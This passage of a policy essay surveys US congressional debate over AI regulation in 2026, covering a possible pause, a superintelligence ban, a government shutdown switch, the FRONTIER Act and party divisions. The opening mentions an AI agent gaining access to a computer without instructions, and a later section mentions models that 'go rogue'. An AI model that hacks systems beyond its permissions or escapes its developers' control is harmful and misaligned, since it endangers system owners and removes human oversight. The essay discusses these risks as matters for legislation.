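Other existing laws are also poorly suited to the problem. The main federal hacking law generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally gained access to a computer, which prosecutors might struggle to prove if an AI agent acted without instructions. Antitrust law could also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, which is why Amodei wanted permission to coordinate. Congress could avoid this problem by having a regulator set the limits, so competitors would not need to agree among themselves. Wimbish and Dayen have good reason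 to warn against a private agreement, but the same concern is also a reason for a public rule.

Three days later, the *Prospect* published another answer, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), which called for Congress to rebuild the technology office that Newt Gingrich closed in 1995. Such an office could have told senators what they could and could not conclude from the Hugging Face attack. Without it, legislators had to rely heavily on employees and executives of the companies they wanted to regulate.

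Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubted that Congress could regulate the industry at all. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he said that technology executives write their own rules and finance the politicians who pass them. His claim is a reason to look closely at any bill the companies like, but it would not justify rejecting embedded evaluators if the companies opposed them.

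### The moderates' caution about a pause

Other critics accepted that AI needed rules but opposed a pause. According to Newsweek, their main worry was that the United States would lose ground to China. Amodei said he would be open to a pause only if outsiders could verify it and it was "truly global", which he thought unlikely. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek that the government might not have a legal way to impose a pause on the whole industry. Congress could create one by passing a new law.

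Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, called doing nothing or banning AI "a false choice." He and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, formed the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A caucus can arrange briefings and build support, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

Trahan responded to the argument about China by saying that California's frontier AI law had been in force since January and the state was still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. That is fair evidence against the claim that any regulation would drive the industry away. It is little evidence about the effects of a pause, because the California law mainly requires companies to publish their plans and report serious incidents. Sanders proposed working with China. If both countries agreed to stop and each could check that the other had stopped, neither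 would fall behind, but the United States cannot reach that agreement alone.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan compared AI with nuclear power, which the country had managed to put limits around. Newsweek presents her as supporting a pause, though the remark it quotes is about limits in general. She wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which gave a small group of legislators years to learn a technical subject. But in 1946 the federal government owned the country's nuclear material and no other country had the bomb, whereas several private companies now build frontier models and have competitors in China.

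### Proposals for the new Congress

Democrats had several plans by early December, but they did not agree on one.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Permanent ban; a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled 23 September |
| Emergency switch | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs | A federal agency to set standards; government power to shut down models | Previewed by 9 October |
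| Commerce Committee framework | Maria Cantwell | "Constant oversight" by government and independent experts | Framework published in October |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Safety and transparency rules; a revision would add embedded evaluators, near-miss reports and power to pause models | Introduced in summer; Trahan was revising it in December |

PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) calls Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, two leading progressives. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes their proposed department as a police force for the industry. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. A ban would be difficult to enforce because officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone had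 finished building it. A limit on training computation would be easier to enforce, but it could stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need less computation.

A shutdown switch avoids that problem because the government would act only once a particular model looked dangerous. However, somebody would have to notice the danger in time, and a switch at the developer's data centre would not stop stolen copies or open models that people had already downloaded. Inspectors could help spot the danger but could not stop models running elsewhere. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a switch for models that "go rogue", so this was one of the few proposals that could plausibly win votes from both parties.

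Preemption divided the sponsors more than the safety measures did. Beyer and Jacobs both disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws, and Hashim and Irwin report that many Democrats considered it unacceptable for the same reason. Party leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had gone ahead without them. The split predated the September warnings. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described one group that sought compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation.

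Other Democrats focused on issues that had little to do with losing control of AI. Gallego, who had called AI an existential threat in September, published a plan in October to provide public service jobs for people who lose work to AI. Trahan published a separate bill on liability for harm caused by AI. In November, the Nvidia scandal gave the party another line of attack. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) describes reports that the Trump administration had worked to transfer advanced chips to suppliers of the Chinese military. The scandal made AI an issue of national security and corruption as well as safety.

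The House Democrats' AI panel, whose members include Ted Lieu of California, could produce something closer to a party position. The Miami Herald quoted a promise in June to give House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". The framework would still need the support of party leaders and most of the caucus. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, already sees clear dividing lines between the leading presidential candidates. They will have their own reasons to support or reject the framework.

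From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings on AI safety and schedule votes on their own bills. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. Schatz and Van Hollen knew that Republicans controlled the agenda when they demanded immediate action in November, but in the new Congress their own party will have to decide on the text of a bill. Most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax.
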